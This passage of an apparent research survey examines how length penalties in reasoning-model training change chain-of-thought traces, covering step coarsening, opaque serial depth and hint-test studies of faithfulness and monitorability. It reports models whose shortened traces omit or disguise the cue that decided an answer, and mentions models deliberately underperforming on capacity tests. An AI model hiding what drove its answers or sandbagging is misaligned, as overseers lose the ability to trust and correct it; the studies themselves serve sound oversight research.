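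They also compared trained models. On MATH-500, TokenSkip lost 5.2 points while cutting tokens by 11%, and their own method lost 3.2 points while cutting them by 35%. On AIME 2024, TokenSkip lost 12.3 points and their method lost 6.2. The TokenSkip results therefore come from researchers who were promoting a competing method.

### What length-penalized models stop writing

Arora and Zanette counted words associated with three habits in their 7B model's answers to MATH-500. They took words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of backtracking, "check" and "verify" as signs of verification, and "alternatively" and "another way" as signs of exploring other approaches. The table gives each habit's average count per answer, where α is the strength of the length penalty.

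| Model | Backtracking | Verification | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.14 | 4.60 | 6.33 |
| α = 0.05 | 8.89 | 3.29 | 6.99 |
| α = 0.1 | 9.91 | 3.06 | 5.32 |
| α = 0.2 | 5.56 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| α = 0.4 | 6.39 | 1.18 | 2.13 |

With α = 0.1, answers became about 36% shorter. Backtracking fell the most, by 48%, while verification fell by 33% and exploration by 16%. At the two strongest settings, all three fell by about two-thirds or more.

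Before training, the model answered "How much is 1+1?" with more than a page about apples, fingers, Python, Roman numerals and the Peano axioms, which are a formal basis for arithmetic. After training with α = 0.4, its trace was three sentences long. The model could safely drop the deleted text because the only result either trace needed was 2, and everything cut was restatement, checking or digression.

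The strongest penalty reduced accuracy much more on harder problems. An earlier version of the paper reports that α = 0.4 reduced the average MATH-500 answer from 4,044 tokens to 1,719 and accuracy from 93.3% to 83.3%. The two versions report somewhat different results, so these figures may not come from the same training run as the keyword counts. Arora and Zanette suggest that the traces shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. One cannot tell from the keyword counts whether the model lost accuracy because it stopped correcting mistakes or because it left out results it needed.

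Something other than the penalty may have caused some of the decline in these habits. The traces became shorter even with α = 0. In the latest version of their paper, Arora and Zanette attribute this to the training code, which divided by response length. When they removed the division, training with α = 0 no longer changed the length. The keyword counts don't include a model trained with α = 0 for comparison.

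Shorter traces also have less room for words such as "wait", so two researchers who applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B counted "wait" per token. This rate fell too. Among correct rollouts for the same problem, the longest had a higher rate on average than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also discouraged the word. But on multiple-choice questions, the model trained with the penalty used "wait" more often in its short answers than the original model did in answers of the same length.

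In *Leash* (2025), a length penalty that adapts during training cut the average trace from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Words linked to summarizing and rethinking became much rarer and then recovered slightly, while words linked to planning kept declining. *Leash* interprets the recovery as a sign that the model kept a limited ability to correct itself.

Longer traces don't always contain more backtracking. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example solutions made traces longer but reduced backtracking from about 24 times per trace to 14.4. Reinforcement learning left the total almost unchanged but shifted backtracking toward problems the model could solve.

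### A case of coarser steps

The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B also found a case where the steps themselves became coarser. They used 2,400 mathematics problems from Arora and Zanette's training set, with eight rollouts per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, although they tested each saved version of the model only once on each problem.

They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the mistakes. Before training, the model copied out and checked each word, and its count was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, this fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes.

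Checking a paragraph in one step is much more work than checking a word, because the model has to find one unusual spelling among many words without writing them out. The network can examine the words in parallel, so this need not involve a longer chain of dependent operations. The model chose to check a paragraph at a time when it began the trace, so the penalty affected how it planned the task as well as how it worded individual steps.

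When the researchers asked the model to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. The training had therefore changed its default method without removing its ability to use finer steps.

The drop in accuracy was measured on about 100 attempts before training and 100 after, all on the same text. The 10-point fall is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. After training, the model gave sixteen wrong answers, about eight of them from paragraph-level checks. That leaves about eight other errors, close to the six it made before training, so coarser steps could account for most of the decline. But the comparison is with the original model rather than one trained without a length penalty, so other effects of reinforcement learning could also have contributed.

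The model took a different kind of shortcut in a programming task, where it had to move a method out of a class, update any references to it and return the complete code. After another 60 training steps at α = 0.6, the model was tested with 50 attempts per task. Its accuracy fell sharply on two tasks because it often stopped copying the class when it reached the place where the old method had been.

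The model had left out only code that it should have copied unchanged. The omission was in the answer, which the penalty also covered. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one did need an update, performance recovered fully. Another language model that read the traces could not detect the decision to omit code.

### How to measure the difference

Average length and keyword counts would not have revealed that the model had started to check paragraphs instead of words. To detect such a change, researchers need to know how many needed results a trace contains, how much text there is per result, and how often each result is right when the earlier results it uses are right. For the trace at the start of this section, the possible cuts compare as follows:

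| Version | Lines | Needed results | Lines per result | Most divisions in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven lines | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Without lines 1, 3, 4 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Without lines 2 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Line 6 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Comparing step sizes requires the number of needed results as well as the amount of text per result. The three-line trace and the one-line trace both have one line per result, but they differ in the number of needed results, and the largest step in the one-line trace does three times as much work.

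Accuracy per step shows whether the model can manage the larger steps. To measure it, researchers could cut a trace just before a result, have the model write that result many times and count how often it is right. If traces contain fewer results after training but each is as reliable as before, the model can handle the larger steps. If the results also become less reliable, the steps may have become too hard.

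These measurements are easiest when every line has a known form, as in Liu and colleagues' addition problems, where each line was a sum. Ordinary mathematics has no fixed list of results that a solution needs. A model may also find a different solution that needs fewer results, which would shorten the trace without making any step coarser. A fair comparison would therefore include a model trained without the length penalty and use traces that follow the same solution.

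Studies that report all three measurements before and after length-penalized training are hard to find, if any exist. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) comes close by classifying a model's steps before and after reinforcement learning for efficient reasoning. Verification rose from 5.3% of steps to 8.1%, backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, and setting sub-goals from 0.5% to 1.4%, while unproductive steps became less common. These figures are shares of all steps, so if the total number of steps fell by more than about 35%, the model wrote fewer verification steps even though their share rose. The categories also describe a step's purpose, not how much computation it takes, so two steps in the same category may differ greatly in size.

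## Whether shorter traces demand more of a step than one pass can do

Pressure on length can shorten a trace in three ways. The model may drop text that no later step needs, such as repetition. It may learn to do more work between written steps and so need fewer of them. Or it may leave out results it can't reliably compute in one pass, which makes its later steps fail more often. The table shows what each change would do if it happened alone.

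| Change | Trace length | Needed results in the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition goes | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Single-pass capacity grows | Falls | Fall | Rises | Same |
| Steps become too hard | Falls | Fall | Same | Falls |

One training run can produce all three, on different problems or at different stages. Studies of length penalties usually report trace length and final accuracy, which look the same in the first two rows.

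Some reductions in length clearly belong in the first row. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) divides a trace at the point where the correct answer first appears. It calls text after that point "external redundancy" and text before it that adds no new information "internal redundancy". Reinforcement learning with a separate penalty for each shortened the traces of a 1.5B and a 7B model by about 40%, while accuracy stayed competitive. Cutting text after the first correct answer cannot make the steps before it coarser, although it does remove checks.

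Li, Duo and colleagues favour the second explanation. They describe compression as a sign of "internalized, mature capability", since their method shortens traces only on problems that the model has mastered. But traces on mastered problems are also likely to contain the most surplus text. The same doubt applies to Bian and colleagues' results, in which traces shrank by up to 77% while accuracy rose. Neither result shows that the model can do more in one pass than before.

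### How far a correctness reward protects the steps

A reward for right answers gives some protection against the third change, because rollouts with steps that often fail receive less reward on average. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows this effect. The model in the experiment can replace two or three tokens of its trace with a single vector, and a small network called a gate decides when it does so. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote out only 26% of the positions in its traces as ordinary tokens, and its accuracy was 50%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and could also change the gate, it wrote out 83%, and its accuracy was 77%. Xie and colleagues explain that a written step is never less expressive than a vector that replaces it, so the easiest way to gain accuracy is to stop compressing.

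They also trained a version under a constraint that kept most positions as vectors, and it reached the same 77%. Even though this version had to compress, training for correctness moved it toward smaller jumps. The share of positions where one vector stood for three tokens fell from 40% to 9%, while the share where it stood for two rose from 34% to 58%.

A length penalty weakens this protection. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every token costs β. A change that saves ΔL tokens and lowers accuracy by Δp raises the average reward whenever

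βΔL > Δp

With β = 0.001, a saving of 100 tokens outweighs any loss of accuracy below 10 percentage points. Even penalties that always rank right answers above wrong ones can let shorter traces outweigh lost accuracy, as in Arora and Zanette's method. The reward protected accuracy least in the version of ExpThink whose accuracy collapsed. In that version, a right answer more than 10% longer than the shortest one so far received no reward, the same as a wrong answer, so the reward did not favor reliable reasoning that exceeded the limit.

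The protection also covers only the problems used in training. Suppose a model can solve a problem in eight fine steps that are each right 99% of the time, or in four coarse steps that are each right 97% of the time. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the coarse style lowers accuracy by about 4 points (from 92% to 89%), and a modest length penalty could still make it score higher in training. On a problem five times as long, the coarse style lowers accuracy by more than 12 points (from 67% to 54%). If the training set contains only the shorter problems, the reward doesn't reflect this larger loss. A model can also carry a coarse method over to a different task, as with the spelling check described earlier.

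### A model that lost accuracy and gained reward

To show why they did not simply penalize length, Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, which had already learned to write full traces, with the reward

R = correct − 0.005 × tokens

The last column of this table follows from the two before it.

| Stage of training | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
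| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

By step 50, the model was using 49 fewer tokens per problem, which added 0.245 to its average reward, but its accuracy had fallen by 18.3 points, which subtracted 0.183. The average reward therefore rose by 0.062, as the training was meant to make it do. These averages come from test problems and leave out a second term that discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

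With this penalty per token, reasoning was hardly worthwhile. When the researchers fine-tuned the same base model to answer with no trace, it scored 21.2% on GSM8K. Its reward here would be about 0.21, minus the penalty for the few tokens in the answer, which is probably more than the original model received with its full trace.

On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems, the model shortened its traces so much that its average reward fell. Cutting the traces from 41.3 tokens to 17.7 added 0.118 to the reward, but the drop in accuracy from 97.8% to 83.9% subtracted 0.139. These traces were already short, so there was less text to cut. The model seems to have learned to write shorter traces in general, rather than the best length for each kind of problem.

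Another result in the same paper suggests that a 29-token trace can hold the results the model needs for these problems if it is written in equations rather than sentences. After fine-tuning on traces that contain only equations, what appears to be the same 1B model scored 52.8% on GSM8K with 25.2 tokens of reasoning. Under the reward above, this style would earn about 0.40, nearly twice what the penalized model earned at step 50.

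Reinforcement learning therefore missed a solution that was both shorter and far more accurate. It can only reinforce what the model samples, and a model that has learned to explain its work in sentences may rarely write bare equations. Such a model can more easily leave out a sentence, along with the result in it. Xie and colleagues didn't count the results left in the shorter traces, so the evidence for overloaded steps is indirect. It also comes from one small model trained under one strong penalty, a setup they tested as a baseline for their own method.

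Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of omitted text matters. They gave Qwen3-4B traces in which one vector replaced each short run of tokens. When the replaced runs could be anywhere in the trace, accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, dropped from 54.7% to 17.3%. When every number stayed in the text, accuracy was 51.8%, but these traces also kept about 80% of their original length, compared with about 30% for the others.

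### When shorter answers stop being the better ones

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, looked for the point at which a length penalty stops removing surplus text and starts to do harm. At each stage of training, they calculated the correlation between length and correctness within each problem's group of rollouts. For example, if four rollouts have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the correlation is −0.89 when only the two shortest are right and 0 when only the shortest and the longest are right.

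The experiments tested two kinds of length penalty at three strengths each. One applied beyond a fixed length, and the other compared each rollout with the rest of its group. With both, the correlation between length and correctness began negative and drifted toward zero, meaning that shorter rollouts were more often right at first but lost this advantage as training continued. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

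Wang and colleagues define a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking. In their own runs, accuracy was already falling while the correlation was still moving toward zero, which shows a weakness in this definition. The correlation compares rollouts from one version of the model, so it can stay the same if that version uses coarser steps in all its rollouts and they all become less reliable together. The researchers acknowledge that an average over a whole batch can hide a mixture of overthinking and underthinking.

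Truncation may also explain part of the drift. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, whereas the original Qwen3-4B averages more than 12,000 on AIME problems. If some training problems were similarly hard, many long rollouts would have been marked wrong only because they hit the limit. The correlation would then start out negative and weaken as responses came to fit within the limit, even if no step had become harder.

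The final accuracies are stronger evidence, because the researchers also trained each model for correctness alone. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on AIME, HMMT (another competition for school students) and GSM8K.

| Training | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 61.9%, 8,636 tokens | 31.7%, 9,427 tokens | 96.1%, 915 tokens |
| Penalty beyond a fixed length | 54.8%, 6,674 tokens | 26.1%, 8,535 tokens | 94.5%, 777 tokens |
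| Penalty relative to the group | 43.8%, 4,444 tokens | 20.5%, 5,394 tokens | 93.3%, 437 tokens |
| Implicit Compression Regularization | 67.0%, 6,588 tokens | 32.6%, 8,442 tokens | 95.1%, 612 tokens |

Compared with training for correctness only, the group-relative penalty roughly halved the length of responses on both AIME and GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 18 points on AIME and by less than 3 on GSM8K. This would be expected if traces on easy problems contain mostly surplus text and traces on hard ones contain results or checks that the model needs. The scores don't show whether the model lost results or checks.

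The penalties did less damage elsewhere. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 60.6% over seven mathematics tests with or without the group-relative penalty, even though the penalty shortened its responses by 22%. Training for correctness alone had cut Qwen3-4B's responses by about a third but had barely shortened the distilled model's, so the distilled model may have had more left to cut.

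The last row of the table comes from the researchers' own method. It keeps the usual reward for correctness and adds a term that makes the shortest correct rollout in each group more likely. The term doesn't reward short wrong answers and has no effect when every rollout is wrong. On AIME, the resulting model wrote slightly less than the one trained with the fixed-length penalty and scored 12 points higher. As with Llama-3.2-1B, two models with traces of similar length can differ greatly in accuracy, so shorter traces alone can't explain the penalized model's drop in accuracy.

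### Is there a minimum length for each problem?

If leaving out needed results makes a step too hard, accuracy on a given problem might drop suddenly once the trace gets too short. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such thresholds using prompts instead of training. They tested five models released in 2024 on three sets of 500 mathematics problems under each of 31 instructions. Some instructions limited the number of words or steps, and others told the model to use only numbers, write with bad grammar or reason in Chinese.

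They hypothesize that each problem i has a "token complexity" τᵢ for a given model, such that the model is right when its response has at least τᵢ tokens and wrong when it has fewer. On one problem, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with nearly every instruction that led to more than about 53 tokens and failed with nearly all the others. Across the models and datasets, the best-fitting threshold for each problem correctly sorted 90–97% of the responses into right and wrong.

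These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same responses they tested it on. If a model solves a problem with 28 of the 31 instructions, a threshold of zero already classifies 90% of the responses correctly. If the model always or never solves a problem, some threshold fits perfectly whatever the lengths of the responses. The percentages were highest on GSM8K, the easiest dataset.

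The thresholds also depend on the model. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a token complexity of 18 tokens and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 42, though their accuracies with ordinary step-by-step prompts were close (97% and 95%). That fits the idea that a model that can do more in a single pass needs to write less.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the length of a response affects accuracy far more than its form does. GPT-4o's results seem to support this, since it scored 79% on a set of multiple-choice problems both with numbers only and with bad grammar, using around 200 tokens each time. Llama 3.3 70B's results fit less well, because its numbers-only responses were longer than its ungrammatical ones (304 tokens to 217) but less accurate (63% to 68%). The training results above fit even less well, since models with equally long traces differed by more than ten points. A token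 complexity is therefore the minimum for one model as it is currently trained, and further training can change it.

The thresholds give a rough idea of how much text is unnecessary. GPT-4o would need an average of only 24 tokens per problem to reach its best accuracy on GSM8K, if it used only as many as each problem required. It wrote 266 when prompted to think step by step. On the harder MATH-500, the figures were 172 and 635. The possible reduction is therefore elevenfold on GSM8K but less than fourfold on MATH-500, which helps explain why a penalty that is harmless on one test can greatly reduce accuracy on another.

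### What models can do without a trace

None of these results measures single-pass capacity directly. The usual way to measure it is to prevent a model from reasoning in text and see what it can still solve. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers prevent written reasoning by telling the model to answer immediately, switching off its reasoning mode and starting its response with "Answer:". They then repeat the test with meaningless filler tokens before the answer to see whether extra forward passes help without written results.

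A looser method limits the length of the response. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that three models scored 68–95% on tests of general knowledge and school science when responses were limited to 32 tokens. As the paper points out, 32 tokens take 32 forward passes rather than one. They also leave enough room for a short calculation.

Xie and colleagues' models, which they fine-tuned to answer directly, give a clearer comparison on word problems:

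| Test | Llama-3.2-1B, no trace | Llama-3.2-1B, with trace | Qwen3-4B, no trace | Qwen3-4B, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.7% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 100% |
| SVAMP | 43.7% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 82.2% |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 50.2% |

The larger model could solve nearly all the MultiArith problems with no written steps, so a penalty could remove almost its whole trace there with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, removing the trace would cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Larger models also lose accuracy on harder problems when they write no steps. On Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice problems, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer and 81% when it reasoned step by step.

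#### Time horizons

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers also express capacity as a no-CoT time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that a model solves with a 50% success rate without writing any trace. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimate such horizons for frontier models.

A model can safely put much less work into one step of a trace than a horizon of this kind suggests. If a trace has twenty steps and each succeeds half the time, all twenty succeed about once in a million attempts. For all twenty to succeed 90% of the time, each must be right about 99.5% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

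How much shorter than the horizon a step must be depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time the human working time doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the horizon and must be about 190 to 1 for a usable step, so a usable step would be about 190 times shorter than the horizon. Correcting mistakes would allow longer steps, but it takes additional text.

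Human working time is also an imperfect measure of what happens inside a network. A person may need minutes to find one unusual word on a page, while a network can search the page largely in parallel. That person may need only seconds to follow a chain of simple operations that takes the network many layers.

### The ceiling that the architecture sets

Another approach is to calculate the most serial work a network could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent computations a model can do without passing through readable text. To measure it, they rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which adds or otherwise combines two numbers, or applies a function to one. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path.

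A unit that multiplies each of four inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies an activation function has a depth of four levels. The four multiplications happen at the same time, so they count as one level. Adding the products takes two levels, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. The activation function is the fourth level. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, so making a network wider adds little depth, while adding layers increases depth in proportion.

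For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the researchers calculated upper bounds on circuit depth of 4,490 levels for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the model with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the input adds 8 levels to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger model's. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable.

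Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a variant of this measure. The researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They also specify which outputs count as readable text. The model must have started from pretraining on material that people can understand, and later training must not add new kinds of output or give the tokens a different type of content. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

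L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 16,384 and a million tokens, this gives 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling d would add 400, and doubling the number of layers would add another 9,300.

By these rules, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a depth of about 1,900, less than half the other bound for the same network, so the figure depends on how depth is counted. A depth of 1,900 doesn't mean the model can take 1,900 steps of reasoning between tokens, since even one matrix multiplication takes about ten levels. The measure is more useful for comparing architectures under the same rules.

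Sheffield and colleagues find that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. They note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Some reporting suggests that Astra repeats some of its layers before it produces a token, which would make greater depth easier to reach.

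A model's depth limits how much it can compute in a single pass, but training determines how much of that capacity it can use. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Deng and colleagues' stepwise internalization leaves depth unchanged, because it fits more reasoning into the same layers. The same is true of length penalties. A calculation of depth therefore can't show whether a particular step is too hard for a particular model. For example, GPT-2 Small failed at 11-digit multiplication, but other researchers trained a network of the same size to multiply longer numbers.

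### Testing whether capacity grows

The most direct test of the second explanation would measure accuracy without a trace before and after training with a length penalty. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a test. A good version would compare the original model with one trained with the penalty and one trained the same way but only for correctness. If the penalized model solved more problems without a trace than the other two, the penalty probably increased its single-pass capacity. If it did no better but wrote down fewer of the results needed to reach the answer, it would be taking larger steps with the same capacity.

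Sheffield and colleagues describe a difficulty with all such measurements. A model may fail when it answers without a trace because it doesn't try hard at immediate answers, or because it is deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning can bring out what the model can do, but too much may teach it something new. A length penalty adds another complication. A model that has practised short responses may do better on the test just because it is familiar with the format. Giving all three models the same small amount of practice at direct answers would reduce this problem.

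A length penalty could make a model better at taking large steps. When a rollout succeeds despite a large step, training makes the tokens after that step more probable, and with enough repetition the step may become reliable. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on shortcuts the models had taken successfully. The models became more accurate on multi-digit sums that they had often gotten wrong.

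Short training runs seem much less likely to expand what a model can compute in one pass than to change how it uses the ability it already has. Deng and colleagues trained on 808,000 multiplication problems, many times over, to move written steps into the network. Yao and colleagues' models learned to chain four facts only after 100 times the base amount of data. Arora and Zanette, by contrast, shortened traces substantially with 3,200 problems and about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. So little training could easily teach a model to leave out text it never needed, or to attempt larger steps that it could already do some of the time.

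## What a shortened trace still shows about the answer

A trace can contain every result a model needs and still leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a question mentions that a professor favours option C, and the model picks C for that reason. If the trace gives only a technical argument for C, readers won't learn from it that the remark influenced the answer.

Rewarding right answers helps keep results that later steps need in the trace, but no later step depends on the admission "I'll pick C because the professor did". If the length penalty is 0.001 per token, leaving out a 20-token admission raises the reward by 0.02 without reducing accuracy. But the penalty can also favour honesty if the model would otherwise write a 200-token technical argument for C, because a 20-token admission is 180 tokens shorter.

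Researchers measure two related properties. Faithfulness is how well a trace describes what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well an outside reader, usually another language model, can detect a particular influence or behaviour from the trace.

### The hint test

Because researchers can rarely observe what determined an answer, they plant a cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
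2. Ask again with a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

Suppose 1,000 questions include a hint, and the model changes its answer on 200 of them. If 120 of those 200 traces acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness score is 60%. The other 800 questions don't count toward the score.

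Some switches are not caused by the hint, because a model that samples its answers may give different ones to the same question. If 20 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, a model that always acknowledged a hint it used would score only 90%. Training that makes answers less consistent can therefore lower the score even if the model still acknowledges every hint it uses.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything that happens in a network. They tested three small models not specially trained in long reasoning. In every condition, at least 80% of the traces in which a model switched its answer didn't mention the hint. When they sampled many traces per question, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor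 at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

This supports their objection less than it seems to. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 81% of the time, but a monitor usually has only the trace that led to the answer. But Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the content of a trace that never mentions it. Such a trace contributes to the decision even though it doesn't show where the idea came from.

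### One set of models, two conclusions

Arora and Zanette gave the hint test to their 7B models, using 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.622 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.583 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.480 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.518 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.515 |
| Ordinary model without reasoning training | 0.301 |

Every model trained with a length penalty scored below the original, although the strongest penalty didn't produce the lowest score. Arora and Zanette conclude that more compression generally makes models less faithful. As with their keyword counts, they give no score for a model trained with α = 0.

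To detect acknowledgements, they searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "Professor". This method counts "The professor thinks it is D, but I must reason for myself" as an acknowledgement, even if the model then picks D because of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, who warn that keyword searches can mislead because a trace may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer the model has already reached, used a language model as the judge instead. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

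The two researchers who ran the spelling test described earlier also used a language model to rescore Arora and Zanette's models. They counted a trace as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. For every type of hint, faithfulness then rose with the strength of the penalty. When they instead counted any mention of the hint, their scores matched Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error for all but one model, so the disagreement is largely about what to count as faithful.

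After training, traces can mention the hint less often and still give it as a reason more often. Suppose that, out of 100 switched answers, 62 traces mention the hint before training and 25 of those give it as a reason. After training, 52 mention it and 35 of those give it as a reason.

#### Faithfulness at the same length

The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8B Nemotron model on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward, and found that faithfulness rose in both. Across training runs, the increase on MMLU was roughly proportional to how much the reward's length penalty had shortened traces on MATH-500.

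One explanation is that short traces were already more faithful and the penalty only made them more common. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had seen a link between short traces and faithfulness in models without a length penalty. To test this explanation, the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's traces by length and calculated how faithful the original model would have been with the penalized model's mix of lengths.

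For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of its short traces and 40% of its long ones. If 30% of its traces are short, it is faithful 46% of the time overall. If 80% were short, it would be faithful 56% of the time. If the penalized model reaches 70%, the change in lengths explains 10 points of the 24-point rise and leaves 14 points (58%) unexplained. In the real data, the unexplained share was about 59% at the strongest penalty.

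The researchers also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant factor in its choice. They asked in both positive and negative form, to cancel any general tendency to say yes. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalized model more often answered that the hint had been a significant factor than the original model did. This was also true when the researchers presented the original model's traces to the penalized model as its own, so differences between the traces don't explain the result. The researchers have no convincing explanation for the rise in faithfulness.

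### What monitors miss under tight limits

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of length pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target lengths or a penalty on length relative to the other rollouts in the group. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether a planted cue had influenced the answer. The monitor scored higher for detecting real influence and for avoiding false alarms, and the score accounts for answers that matched the cue but weren't caused by it.

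The first set of cues revealed what a user wanted to hear, for instance through messages that showed the user's politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views.

In the second set, 150 medical questions each included a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But when L1's target was 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

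Across all the settings, how much a monitor could detect fell more when training had cut a larger fraction of a model's original trace length, with a correlation of 0.68. The number of tokens alone didn't determine this. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

For Qwen3-8B trained with the 512-token target, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% for the original model. One question described a 15-year-old with rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, and the cue said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both models wrongly chose it. The original model gave the cue as its reason, whereas the trained model gave a clinical argument.

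The share of Qwen3-4B traces that kept the cue but presented it as confirmation of the model's answer rose from 11% to 37%. In one, the model wrote that colleagues "correctly identify" the wrong answer, as if it had reached that answer independently. A keyword search would count this trace as acknowledging the cue, but the trace gives a monitor little reason to think the cue caused the answer.

### Why the findings differ

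Whether a study counts mentions or reliance explains most of the disagreement over Arora and Zanette's models, but not the contrast with the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, whose monitor also checked for reliance and detected less of it under the tightest limit.

The kind of length pressure may matter more. With L1, a model given a 512-token target has to fit every answer into about that length. After training with a relative penalty, a model can still write more when a new question seems to need it. Of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' three methods, the group-relative penalty is the closest to Arora and Zanette's reward. The large losses on medical questions came only with L1's shortest target.

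The amount of compression alone is a less likely explanation. The researchers who found a rise in faithfulness cut Qwen3-4B's output by about 85% in their most compressed version, while L1's 512-token target cut the same model's traces by around 70% on the user-preference test. These figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Faithfulness peaked within the same range of trace lengths in all versions of Qwen3-4B, so stronger pressure to shorten traces might eventually reduce it.

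The hint also affects the results. Moving it between the start, middle and end of the prompt changed the faithfulness rate considerably, and the researchers had to try several positions before reproducing Arora and Zanette's figures. They mainly used the middle, which is common in other studies and made the models switch answers most often. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a 50-point spread in faithfulness across 12 open-weight models, with large differences between types of hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% and the newer V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%.

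Training data could also matter. All these models were trained to be brief on mathematics problems with no planted hints, so they had no chance to learn that leaving a hint out of the trace saves tokens. If the training problems contained hints, a model could follow one, omit it from the trace and get a higher reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it in toy tasks, and MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count.

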